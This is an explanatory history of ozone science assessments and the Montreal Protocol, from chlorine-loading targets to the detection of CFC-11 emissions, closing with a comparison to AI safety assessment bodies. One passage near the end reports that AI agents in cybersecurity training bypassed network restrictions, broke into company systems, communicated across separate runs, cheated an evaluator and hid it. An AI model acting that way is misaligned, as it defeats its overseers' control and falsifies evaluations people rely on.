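Emissions are estimated from production records, with a delay for the CFCs that stay inside refrigerators and foams for years before they escape. Adding up the contributions of all the gases gives the total. Michael Prather and Robert Watson made such calculations in *Transient Scenarios for Atmospheric Chlorine and Bromine*, which is both an appendix to the synthesis and a section of Watson, Kurylo and colleagues' *Present State of Knowledge of the Upper Atmosphere 1990* (1990). Among other things, they tested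 how the results would change if some countries phased out CFCs late or if the estimated lifetimes of the gases were wrong.

Two results follow from the formula. If emissions stay constant, the gas approaches its steady state:

eventual level = yearly emission × lifetime

If emissions stop, the fraction of a gas left in the atmosphere after t years is e^(−t/lifetime). Methyl chloroform, a common cleaning solvent, has a lifetime of 6.3 years, so a fifth of it would remain after ten years. CFC-12 has a lifetime of about a century, so nine-tenths would remain. Ending methyl chloroform emissions could therefore lower the chlorine level soon, but how long the ozone hole lasted would depend largely on the amount of CFCs released.

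Governments could use chlorine loading to set a target even though the models used for assessments did not reproduce the hole. The large Antarctic ozone losses had started in the late 1970s, when the air contained 1.5–2 ppb of chlorine. By 1989 it contained about 3 ppb. If the hole had appeared as chlorine passed 2 ppb, the sensible aim was to get back below that level. Governments could rely on measurements to link chlorine to the hole, and on fairly simple arithmetic to work out how emissions affected chlorine. They did not need to calculate from the chemistry how much ozone a given amount of chlorine would destroy, which the modellers had failed to do.

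The 1989 reports show that that step was much less certain. The predicted loss at high latitudes under the existing Protocol was 7–11% in the July report and 4–12% in the November one. Models that allowed for rising carbon dioxide, which cools the stratosphere and slows ozone destruction, gave only 3.5–7%. None of them included reactions on ice crystals. The chlorine forecast for 2050 stayed at about 8 ppb throughout.

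By a rough calculation, reaching the target would have taken about 55 years even if emissions had stopped at once. The 1989 level of 3 ppb presumably included about 0.6 ppb from natural methyl chloride, so the remaining 2.4 ppb, from human-made gases, would have to fall to 1.4 ppb. If all of it had the lifetime of CFC-12, this would take 102 × ln(2.4/1.4) years. Prather and Watson expected it to take until the latter half of the 21st century, since chlorine would keep rising for some years first. Every further year of CFC emissions at the 1989 rate would delay the date by about five years, because a gas with a lifetime of a century declines by only about 1% a year.

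The target had its own weaknesses. Scientists had seen chlorine pass 2 ppb only once, as it rose, and had to assume that the hole would close at the level where it had opened. According to the synthesis, this would hold only if the climate stayed as it was and bromine did not increase. Scientists also could not use chlorine loading to predict what might happen between 3 and 8 ppb. The appendix warns governments to "be prepared for new thresholds" of ozone loss in the Arctic, but does not say where they might lie.

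### A 50% cut compared with a phase-out

All five cases assume that every country takes part and that demand for the goods and services then using CFCs grows by 3% a year until 2050. In the last four, CFC production ends in 2000, and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) take over part of the market. These substitutes contain chlorine, but most of them break down before they reach the stratosphere. UNEP gives these results:

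| Controls | Chlorine in 2050 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (50% cut in CFCs) | about 8 ppb | about 10 ppb by 2100 |
| CFC phase-out only | about 6 ppb | about 7 ppb by 2100 |
| CFC phase-out, methyl chloroform frozen at its 1986 level | about 4.5 ppb | constant |
| Phase-out of CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride | about 3.5 ppb | constant |
| The same, with fewer and less harmful HCFCs | slightly below 3 ppb | below 2 ppb after 2100 |

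Atmospheric chlorine was at 3 ppb in 1989 and would rise by another 5 ppb by 2050 under the Montreal Protocol. Replacing the Protocol's 50% cut in CFCs with a full phase-out would prevent only 2 ppb of that rise. Also phasing out methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, which the Protocol did not cover, would prevent another 2.5 ppb.

The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. At 3% a year, methyl chloroform emissions in 2050 would be 6.6 times those of 1986. If the market had stopped growing on its own, controls would have mattered much less. But methyl chloroform was already contributing about as much to ozone loss as CFC-11 or CFC-12, because people used so much of it.

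The last two rows differ only in the HCFCs. In the fourth case, HCFCs replace half of the CFC market and do 5% as much damage to ozone per kilogram as CFC-11, so they do 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 of the damage CFC-11 would do if it supplied the whole market. In the fifth, they replace a fifth of the market and do 2% as much damage per kilogram, which gives 0.004. Even this sixfold reduction would not bring chlorine below 2 ppb before 2100. Prather and Watson found that HCFCs would hardly delay the recovery if countries stopped using them between about 2030 and 2050, which was a good reason to treat them as temporary.

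### London and Copenhagen

The parties could not reach the target by adjustment alone, since an adjustment applies only to chemicals already on the Protocol's list. At both meetings they therefore combined an adjustment with an amendment:

| Meeting | By adjustment | By amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | phase-out by 2000 of the five CFCs and, except for essential uses, the three halons | phase-outs for the other fully halogenated CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform; reporting on HCFCs; a fund for developing countries |
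| Copenhagen, November 1992 | earlier phase-outs, by the end of 1993 for halons and the end of 1995 for CFCs | limits on HCFCs leading to a distant phase-out; a freeze on methyl bromide; a ban on hydrobromofluorocarbons |

In London the governments went somewhat further than their experts. The technology panel had thought that a few uses of CFCs would continue 5–10 years after 2000, and most of its halon specialists had preferred 2005. Governments evidently learned from the assessment roughly what was possible, and chose a date at the strict end of that range.

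UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology and Economic Assessment Panels* (1999) measures each decision by its effect on total chlorine and bromine. The London controls greatly slowed the growth expected between 2000 and 2040, but rapid growth could still have returned later. The Copenhagen controls were the first under which scientists could forecast that the total would peak and decline. The London agreement, often described as the full phase-out, left HCFCs without limits and gave developing countries ten more years.

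WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1991), again led by Albritton and Watson, came between the two meetings. It included the trend analysis that found ozone falling over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. The loss now extended into spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun. The assessors also identified methyl bromide, a pesticide, as a significant cause of ozone loss, and the parties added it to the treaty the following year. Meanwhile the technology panel had found that various substitutes would allow a virtual phase-out of CFCs between 1995 and 1997. The date agreed in Copenhagen falls at the start of that range.

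Within days of the assessment, in October 1991, DuPont moved up its own deadlines to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs, and the head of the EPA, William Reilly, said the government would seriously consider earlier dates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*. President Bush then announced that the United States would stop producing CFCs by the end of 1995, whatever other countries did. In Copenhagen, the parties agreed on the same date.

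### What caused the tightening

Parson (2003), in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, gives most weight to the scientific results. In his account, scientists resolved the two alarming claims of 1985, the Antarctic loss and the supposed rapid loss worldwide, in the year after the Protocol, and this spread the calls to eliminate the chemicals. He considers the assessment panels the central part of the arrangements that let the treaty adapt to new knowledge.

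The events of March 1988 fit his account well. When Heckert refused the senators, the aircraft results from Antarctica had been public for five months, so the ozone hole alone had not persuaded DuPont to give up CFCs. The panel then reported a measured ozone loss over the populated north, and the company changed its mind within days. If DuPont had already decided on a phase-out for commercial reasons, its chairman would be very unlikely to have refused in writing 20 days before the company agreed to one. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the senators' letter was widely seen as an embarrassment for the company.

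Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the decision was less sudden than it looked, because DuPont had seen since 1986 that its future lay with substitutes and the panel only sped up the change. A manager at its British rival ICI said at the time that it had been "quite clear" that CFCs would eventually disappear. DuPont also knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules, and that customers would switch sooner if the largest producer announced its exit. Malloy, its vice-president for external affairs, wanted it to act before its competitors so that it would get most of the credit. The company had been studying the financial effects for two years, though it may be true, as one of its managers later told Congress, that nobody had discussed them "that week".

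Smith (1998), in a critical study of DuPont's ethics, reports that CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, only 2% of the company's sales. Until 1988 the share of sales that the CFC business spent on research into substitutes was less than half the company's average for research, which suggests that DuPont was not hurrying towards a phase-out after 1986. Smith thinks spending rose because the Protocol had by then guaranteed a market for substitutes. The panel's report also came out in 1988, so her figures can't show how much each contributed.

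The timing is harder to interpret because Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, was a member of the panel. Its reviewers had met in January, so at least one DuPont scientist knew the likely findings before Heckert's refusal. As soon as the report was public, McFarland and Joe Steed recommended ending nearly all CFC production, and senior managers agreed in less than a week. McFarland may have had to keep the results confidential until the report came out. But publication may also have mattered to DuPont as much as the findings, because it changed what Congress and customers would do.

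Both accounts are probably right. DuPont moved in March 1988 because of the panel's findings, and it could afford to because its CFC business was small and not very profitable. A company that depended on CFCs for half its income might have attacked the same report.

By 1990 the prospects for substitutes mattered more than DuPont's opinion of the science. That January the company testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaigning website that cites a congressional committee. In October 1991 DuPont chose 1996 as its own deadline. There is good evidence that the technology had improved quickly, though DuPont may have exaggerated the difficulty. Electronics firms, for instance, began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement for CFC-113, or changed the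 process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

This progress on substitutes was partly a result of the treaty, because each stricter deadline made the search for them more worthwhile. The substitutes in turn help explain the Copenhagen decision.

American law pushed in the same direction. Congress was considering bills that went beyond the Protocol when DuPont reversed its position, and in 1990 it added limits on HCFCs to the Clean Air Act, including an eventual ban on the most widely used one. It also taxed the extra profits that producers could make as CFCs became scarce. Domestic rules again gave American firms a reason to want similar rules for their foreign competitors. In 1991 DuPont's executives urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out, citing new results from flights over the Arctic. The company was investing heavily in substitutes by then, and an earlier deadline would help sell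 them.

Public pressure had its clearest effect on goods that consumers could easily refuse. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* describes 15 makers of foam containers that gave up CFCs under growing pressure, well before any law required it. The change affected only a small part of CFC use, and consumers had much less influence over the coolant in an office building. But it showed that at least one industry could change within a year.

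European governments had resisted deep cuts in Montreal, but in March 1989 the European Community's environment ministers agreed to end CFC production and use by 2000. In May, governments meeting in Helsinki declared the same goal for the Protocol as a whole. Both decisions came before the synthesis report, so it cannot have led governments to support a CFC phase-out. Its main contribution was to show that phasing out CFCs would not be enough, and to put methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride on the agenda for London. Economics may also have contributed to Europe's change of position. European firms still sold CFCs for spray cans, and the technology and economics panels found that ending this use was among the cheapest cuts.

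Without the Ozone Trends Panel, the Protocol's own science panel would still have reported in 1989, and governments would still have had to review the controls in 1990. The simplest estimate is that the Trends Panel brought the evidence of northern ozone loss forward by about eighteen months. That estimate may be too low, because the 1989 assessors built on the Trends Panel's corrections to the old station records, which nobody else had made.

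The London agreement might have failed without its fund for developing countries, which no scientific finding explains. Industrial countries used more than 80% of all CFCs, and developing countries saw no reason to pay for a problem that others had caused. Developing countries' demand was still small, and the technology panel estimated that even if their refrigerator output grew by 30% a year, the CFC-12 needed for those refrigerators in 2000 would be less than 2% of the world's 1986 CFC consumption. But according to the synthesis, chlorine could not be brought below its 1989 level unless participation was almost complete. The industrial countries agreed to pay and promised to help with access to new technology, though they rejected compulsory licensing of their companies' processes. The fund began as an interim arrangement in 1990, and the parties made it permanent in Copenhagen.

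## Later surprises under the regular ozone assessments, 1993–2026

After the Copenhagen meeting, the parties to the Montreal Protocol received scientific assessments in 1994 and 1998, and have received one every four years since. A fixed cycle makes the science hard for governments to ignore, but it could leave them without an official answer when something unexpected happens between reports. The best test of this arrangement came in 2018, when scientists found strong signs that somebody was making CFC-11 again, years after production should have ended everywhere. Governments and their panels responded between regular reports, and most of the extra emissions soon stopped. They could respond because the necessary measurements existed, but some of the measurements that would reveal another surprise are now at risk.

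### How long an assessment takes

Writing and review take up much of the time. Work on the 2022 assessment began early in 2020, according to WMO. About 230 scientists from 30 countries took part, and more than 100 reviewers sent over 3,500 comments on the first drafts. In July 2022, 74 people met in Geneva and approved the summary line by line.

NOAA's timetable for the 2026 assessment required journals to have accepted every cited paper by 1 June 2026. A paper accepted a day later would have to wait for the next regular report, presumably at the end of 2030. The Ozone Trends Panel took only 17 months from its formation to its summary.

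The parties decided in 1992 that the panels must tell them about any significant development without waiting for the next assessment, and they repeated this in their instructions for the 2022 report. WMO's list of assessments includes two special reports, one on methyl bromide in 1992 and one on CFC-11 in 2021.

### The Arctic warning of 1992

Scientists also have to be willing to report alarming news. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists tend to be reluctant to do so. They argue that because science values restraint, scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. The paper calls this "erring on the side of least drama", and one of its two main examples is ozone loss over the Arctic.

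In January 1992 a NASA aircraft campaign found greatly elevated chlorine monoxide in the Arctic stratosphere. On 3 February the agency warned in a press release that a major ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, which prevented polar stratospheric clouds from forming, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of spreading panic for ideological reasons, and a NOAA scientist implied that this was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

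Severe Arctic loss came later, in the winter of 2010–11, when ozone there fell to its lowest recorded level after an unusually long cold spell. NASA compared the loss with the hole in some Antarctic years. Brysse and colleagues also quote two ozone scientists interviewed in 2009: Jon Shanklin of the Halley team, who spoke of a "crying wolf principle" in assessments, and Neil Harris, who thought that each report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

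This is good evidence that scientists suffer for a failed warning, but it does not show that ozone assessors understated the Arctic risk. NASA's 1992 warning was, if anything, too strong, and the spokesman was talking about press releases. Harris was describing climate reports, as was Shanklin when he said that scientists' best guesses were worse than what they published. The paper's section on ozone never compares an assessment's Arctic forecast with what happened.

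Such a comparison gives a mixed result. The 2002 assessment judged a future Arctic hole like the Antarctic one unlikely, which looks somewhat complacent after the Arctic ozone loss of 2011. But 2011 was an exceptional winter, and a forecast that calls an event unlikely isn't necessarily wrong if the event happens. The 1989 assessors also warned about new thresholds in the Arctic, which scientists avoiding drama would be unlikely to do.

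A missing process can also make forecasts too low, as the missing surface reactions did before 1985. The second main example in *Climate change prediction* is similar. In 2007 the IPCC forecast a sea level rise of 0.18–0.59 metres by 2100, leaving out possible changes in how fast the polar ice sheets flow. But the IPCC authors knew about this gap, and Brysse and colleagues reasonably ask why they chose the least alarming of several ways to handle it. Caution may well affect how assessors handle a process they know is missing, but it can't explain why they overlook one.

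Testing whether assessors are biased would require many forecasts. If they had no bias, about half of all outcomes would be worse than the central estimate, and five worse outcomes in a row would happen by chance once in 32 times. In the climate comparisons that Brysse and colleagues cite, the forecasts were mostly too low, but the comparisons share much of their data, so they are weaker evidence than five independent cases. For Arctic ozone there are only one or two cases.

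The failed warning may still have been useful, because eight days after the press release President Bush announced an earlier date for ending American CFC production. He was already under pressure from Congress and the 1991 assessment, so the release was at most one reason among several.

### How scientists inferred new CFC-11 emissions

The Protocol required even developing countries to end CFC production by 2010, and reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast after 2012 as in the ten years before. The slowdown mattered because CFC-11 still supplied about a quarter of the chlorine reaching the stratosphere.

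They worked out the emissions with the same bookkeeping that governments had used for chlorine loading, but in reverse:

emissions = yearly change in the amount + (amount ÷ lifetime)

CFC-11 has a lifetime of about 50 years, so about 2% of it breaks down each year. Between 2002 and 2012 the amount in the air fell by only about 0.8% a year, so new emissions must have replaced the other 1.2%. After 2012 it fell by about 0.4% a year, which puts emissions at 1.6%. The air held roughly 7% less CFC-11 by then, so this rough calculation gives an increase of about a quarter in the tonnes emitted each year. Montzka's team estimated an increase of 25 ± 13%, or 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year.

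Scientists expected some emissions from old foams and refrigerators, but these leaks should shrink as the stock of CFC-11 in them, called the bank, runs down. The increase therefore pointed to unreported new production.

The main alternative to new emissions was a change in the winds. If air had begun to rise more slowly through the stratosphere, less CFC-11 would have broken down each year, which would have looked like new emissions. An error in the assumed lifetime of CFC-11 would have mattered less, since it would have shifted the estimates for both periods by similar amounts. Montzka's team ran three-dimensional models and found that changes in the stratosphere might account for up to half of the apparent increase.

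Other measurements suggested that the winds did not explain all of it. The difference in CFC-11 between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half, as one would expect from a new northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases.

The increase had started at least five years before anyone published it. This delay came from the measurements rather than the assessment cycle. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year adds only about 0.6 parts per trillion to a gas present at about 230, and it takes several years of data to tell such a small change from ordinary variation.

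### Tracing the source

Stations that track the global average are in remote places, where the air is well mixed, so their measurements can show that emissions have risen but reveal little about where. Finding the source requires frequent measurements near industrial regions. Two stations happened to be well placed for this, one at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and the other on the Japanese island of Hateruma.

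When the wind blows from a polluted region, CFC-11 at such a station rises above its background level for some hours or days. Scientists run a weather model to find out where the air came from and how strongly emissions from each region would affect the reading. For each measurement,

CFC-11 above background = sum over all regions of (effect of one tonne emitted there × tonnes emitted there)

One reading can't identify the source, because many combinations of regions would produce it. Thousands of readings under different winds narrow the possibilities.

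Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported in *Nature* in May 2019 that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had averaged 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. Separately, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, had reported in July 2018 that foam makers in several Chinese provinces were using CFC-11.

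Rigby's team found no significant increase elsewhere in eastern Asia, or in other regions where stations could have detected one. But much of the world has no such station. If the factories had been out of range of the stations at Gosan and Hateruma, scientists would have known that somebody was breaking the treaty but not where.

### The response between reports

The parties met in Quito in November 2018, six months after Montzka's paper appeared, and asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate. The regular 2018 assessment was being completed at about the same time and could only report the finding. Scientists and officials held a special meeting in Vienna in March 2019, and Rigby's paper followed two months later.

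In November 2019 the parties also asked the scientists preparing the next regular assessment to compare emissions calculated from atmospheric measurements with those implied by countries' own reports, to help explain discrepancies and unidentified sources. The special report on CFC-11 came out in 2021.

By then emissions had fallen. In February 2021 Montzka and colleagues estimated that the world had emitted 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, which was 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes less than in 2018 and close to the 2008–2012 average. In a companion paper, Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014–2017, and no higher than before the increase. Emissions of two related chemicals had dropped there one to two years earlier, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017–2018. Some of this decline may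 therefore have begun before the first *Nature* paper made the problem public.

Park's team thought prompt reporting and action by Chinese industry and government may have prevented a substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery. That seems fair for the later part of the fall in emissions. The special report came two years afterwards, so it can't have caused the fall. The panels were more useful for giving governments a common account of a sensitive accusation and for changing what the next assessment looked for.

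Montzka's team estimated that the new production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the bank held in foams. WMO reported in 2022 that observers had located the source of at least half the unexpected emissions. It could not tell whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped, because the size of the bank was too uncertain and the gaps in the monitoring network were too large.

### Emissions that the treaty allows

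The 2022 assessors also listed unexplained emissions of several other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and HFC-23. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that the Protocol has covered since its Kigali Amendment of 2016, and its emissions were as much as eight times larger than expected. The discrepancy was still a concern when governments met in Kigali in November 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

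Some of these gases probably leak from legal production. The Protocol exempts feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making something else. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) gives the study's estimate as about 3.6%, and reports that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Together, these figures imply that emissions in 2024 were about 19 times what a 0.5% leak rate would have produced in 2000.

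The study estimates that feedstock emissions will delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, with a range of 6 to 11. In 2022 the assessors estimated that eliminating these emissions would return chlorine and bromine to 1980 levels almost four years sooner. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the estimated effect of the emissions has evidently grown.

Governments have found this harder to deal with than CFC-11. With CFC-11, somebody was breaking a clear rule, whereas limits on feedstocks would need a new agreement affecting lawful industries. The parties discussed such limits in November 2025 but could not agree, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

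### The ozone layer in December 2026

The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years by average size from 7 September to 13 October, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). It reached about 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September. Fakti's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size* (2026) reports that the hole was shallow for its size, though its headline is wrong about the record. Ozone at the South Pole fell to 105 DU, compared with 92 DU in October 2006.

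A year earlier the hole had been the fifth smallest since 1992, with a one-day maximum of 22.9 million square kilometres, and had begun breaking up nearly three weeks early, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). The maximum area then grew by 19% in a single year. Chlorine can't explain the difference between the two years, because ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared, or little more than 1% a year.

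The weather explains the size of the 2026 hole much better. Amy Butler of NOAA said in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the large atmospheric waves that usually disturb the polar vortex were especially weak in August and September. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 levels.

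One year's hole is therefore weak evidence for or against recovery, and gradual changes over several years are more informative. The hole has been forming later in the season in recent years, and in 2018 scientists reported that satellite data showed a 20% decrease in winter ozone depletion over Antarctica between 2005 and 2016.

Recovery elsewhere is less certain. WMO reported in 2022 that ozone was increasing in the upper stratosphere, as models predicted, but had low confidence in any recovery of total ozone outside the Antarctic region. Models simulated a small recovery in the lower stratosphere over the middle latitudes, but measurements did not show it, and nobody had explained the disagreement.

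The 2022 assessors expected total ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over most of the rest of the world. NASA now expects the Antarctic to recover in the 2070s but doesn't explain the change. Feedstock emissions are a plausible reason, although the estimated seven-year delay is for the middle latitudes.

WMO has released the 55-page executive summary of the 2026 assessment, and the full report is due at the end of December. The summary updates the trends in ozone and the gases that destroy it, and covers the effects of deliberately adding particles to the stratosphere to cool the climate. This year's large hole formed after the final draft was finished, so any proper assessment of it will probably have to wait for the next cycle.

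### Measurements at risk

The monitoring network that detected the CFC-11 emissions still has large gaps. In 2022 the assessors warned that scientists could not identify or quantify emissions from many regions, and in November 2025 the parties adopted a decision on improving regional monitoring. But in September 2026 WMO warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

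Maps of total ozone look fairly safe for now. NASA made them with an instrument on the Suomi NPP satellite until 2025, then switched in 2026 to one of the same type on NOAA-20. The greater risk is losing satellite instruments that measure reactive chlorine, water vapour and tracers of air movement at different heights. In 2022 WMO warned that several were due to retire within a few years, and that without replacements scientists would find it harder to monitor and explain changes in the ozone layer.

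The 2018 evidence of Antarctic recovery came from such an instrument, the Microwave Limb Sounder on NASA's Aura satellite, launched in 2004. Without it or a successor, scientists could still map a hole as large as the one in 2026, but they would have much less evidence about whether a strong vortex or extra chlorine had caused it.

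## How far the ozone experience applies to scientific assessment of AI

Two international groups now write scientific assessments of AI for governments. One published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and the other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), released its first findings in July 2026. Both have issued extra documents between regular reports, as the ozone panels did about CFC-11. In other ways they are in a much weaker position than the ozone assessors, who could check their instruments, read other groups' records, and give governments a quantity to limit under a treaty that was easy to tighten. Comparisons with ozone that are not attributed to a named author are inferences from the two histories, not published findings.

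### How the two bodies deal with new evidence

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley in November 2023. According to a UK government notice titled *International AI Safety Report*, Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and an interim version came out in May 2024. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel, but the more than 100 independent experts who contributed had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The advisers gave only technical feedback, according to the report's *Second Key Update* (2025), and the report does not endorse any particular policy.

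By autumn 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had concluded that one report a year was too slow. Their article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, introduced a shorter format, the Key Update, to give policymakers evidence between editions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) dates the first, on capabilities and risks, to 15 October 2025, and its *Second key update* (2025) dates the second, on safeguards and risk management, to 25 November. The next full edition came out on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). After about nine months without new material, readers received three documents in under four months. An ozone paper that missed the June 2026 deadline would normally have to wait about four years for the next assessment.

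The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, from more than 2,600 applicants. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Panel must write an annual report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN member states. It can also issue thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The UN calls it an "early-warning system", but it cannot make rules, and its mandate excludes military AI. The UN's list of its functions does not include a right to see companies' records.

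The AI panel's members first met in March 2026 and finished a preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Ozone Trends Panel took 17 months, mostly because its scientists recalculated the measurements themselves, whereas the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its job as synthesising and analysing existing research. A more comprehensive AI report is expected in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The next Global Dialogue is due in New York in May of that year, according to Legit.ng's *As AI agents evolve, UN panel calls for stronger safety measures*.

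The UN Panel reported on a serious incident without waiting for its next annual report. On 21 September 2026 it published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief described how AI agents (programs that plan and act on their own, using software tools) got out of control between May and July 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing them on cybersecurity tasks. The agents bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also communicated between test runs that should have been separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps. The Panel relied on disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an independent investigation by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

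The UN Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post revised versions at the same address and list the earlier ones. The scientists in Punta Arenas did much the same with their preliminary findings in 1987. This is a good way to report urgent evidence, because readers get it early and can later see what changed.

But the UN Panel chose to write the brief, whereas the ozone panels must report significant developments between assessments. The AI Key Updates were also voluntary, written because their authors judged that the field had changed. Leaving the decision to the UN Panel worked in 2026, when one of its co-chairs had long been concerned about this kind of incident. It might work less well for a development that no member was watching for.

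The EPA left the ozone hole out of its risk assessment because too much about it was uncertain. The UN Panel avoided a similar mistake. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control over AI, but the Panel refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

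The UN Panel's explanation of the incident is less certain than its account of the events, much as Farman's chemistry was less certain than his measurements. The Panel blames neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. One incident cannot show how much each contributed, so the claim that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling" depends heavily on the wider research the Panel cites.

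Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the UN Panel with Bengio, said its members had been deliberately cautious in the preliminary report and had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Applied strictly, this rule would have kept the Halley paper out of an assessment in May 1985, when it was a single report from one station. But the UN Panel's mandate also includes documenting scientific disagreements, so it can report a well-checked observation while saying that experts dispute the cause, as the ozone assessors should have done.

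The two bodies are less independent than they may seem. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. The UN Panel also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late. The early ozone assessments had a similar weakness, because they all drew on the same few modellers. Agreement between the two AI bodies should probably count for less than agreement between two groups with different members and sources.

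Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report does not resolve how the UN Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The panel's members must disclose conflicts of interest and promise not to take instructions from governments. The ozone case suggests that such rules matter less than whether outsiders can repeat the work. The Ozone Trends Panel had a DuPont scientist as a full member, and NASA judged its own satellite, yet the panel's northern result held up when other scientists checked it in 1991. Whether outsiders could check a finding about AI in the same way depends on the quality of the tests and on who can see the records.

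### Checking the instruments

The Ozone Trends Panel was useful mainly because it found which instruments were wrong and by how much. In AI, the corresponding instruments are benchmarks (sets of test tasks) and the statistical methods that turn test results into a measure of ability.

One widely used measure is METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. In simplified form, METR fits a curve like this to a model's results:

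chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, that chance is one half. The UN Panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can do has doubled every four to seven months.

In March 2026 METR published a correction, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, that cut its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. An error of this size would have been ruinous in ozone research, where misjudging a metal plate by a few per cent was enough to make ozone appear to be declining worldwide. It matters much less for time horizons because they grow so fast. A 20% cut equals log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the corrected trend reaches any given level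 only about six weeks later than the old one.

A more serious problem is that the tasks are too short to measure the best models reliably. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, and the evaluators have no tasks longer than that. Under the formula, the horizon is 64 hours if b is 1, but about 116 hours if b is 0.7. When a model succeeds at nearly all the shorter tasks, the evaluators can learn little about b from its results, so the estimate depends mainly on what they assume b to be. In June METR said that none of its time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was robust.

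NASA's ozone team had a similar difficulty in 1984, when its readings over Antarctica fell below the range of its standard profiles. METR handled its out-of-range values better, at least in public, by telling readers straight away that it did not trust the numbers. But NASA could eventually check its values against the Dobson network, while AI evaluators have no comparable standard for a model that performs beyond the range of every existing test.

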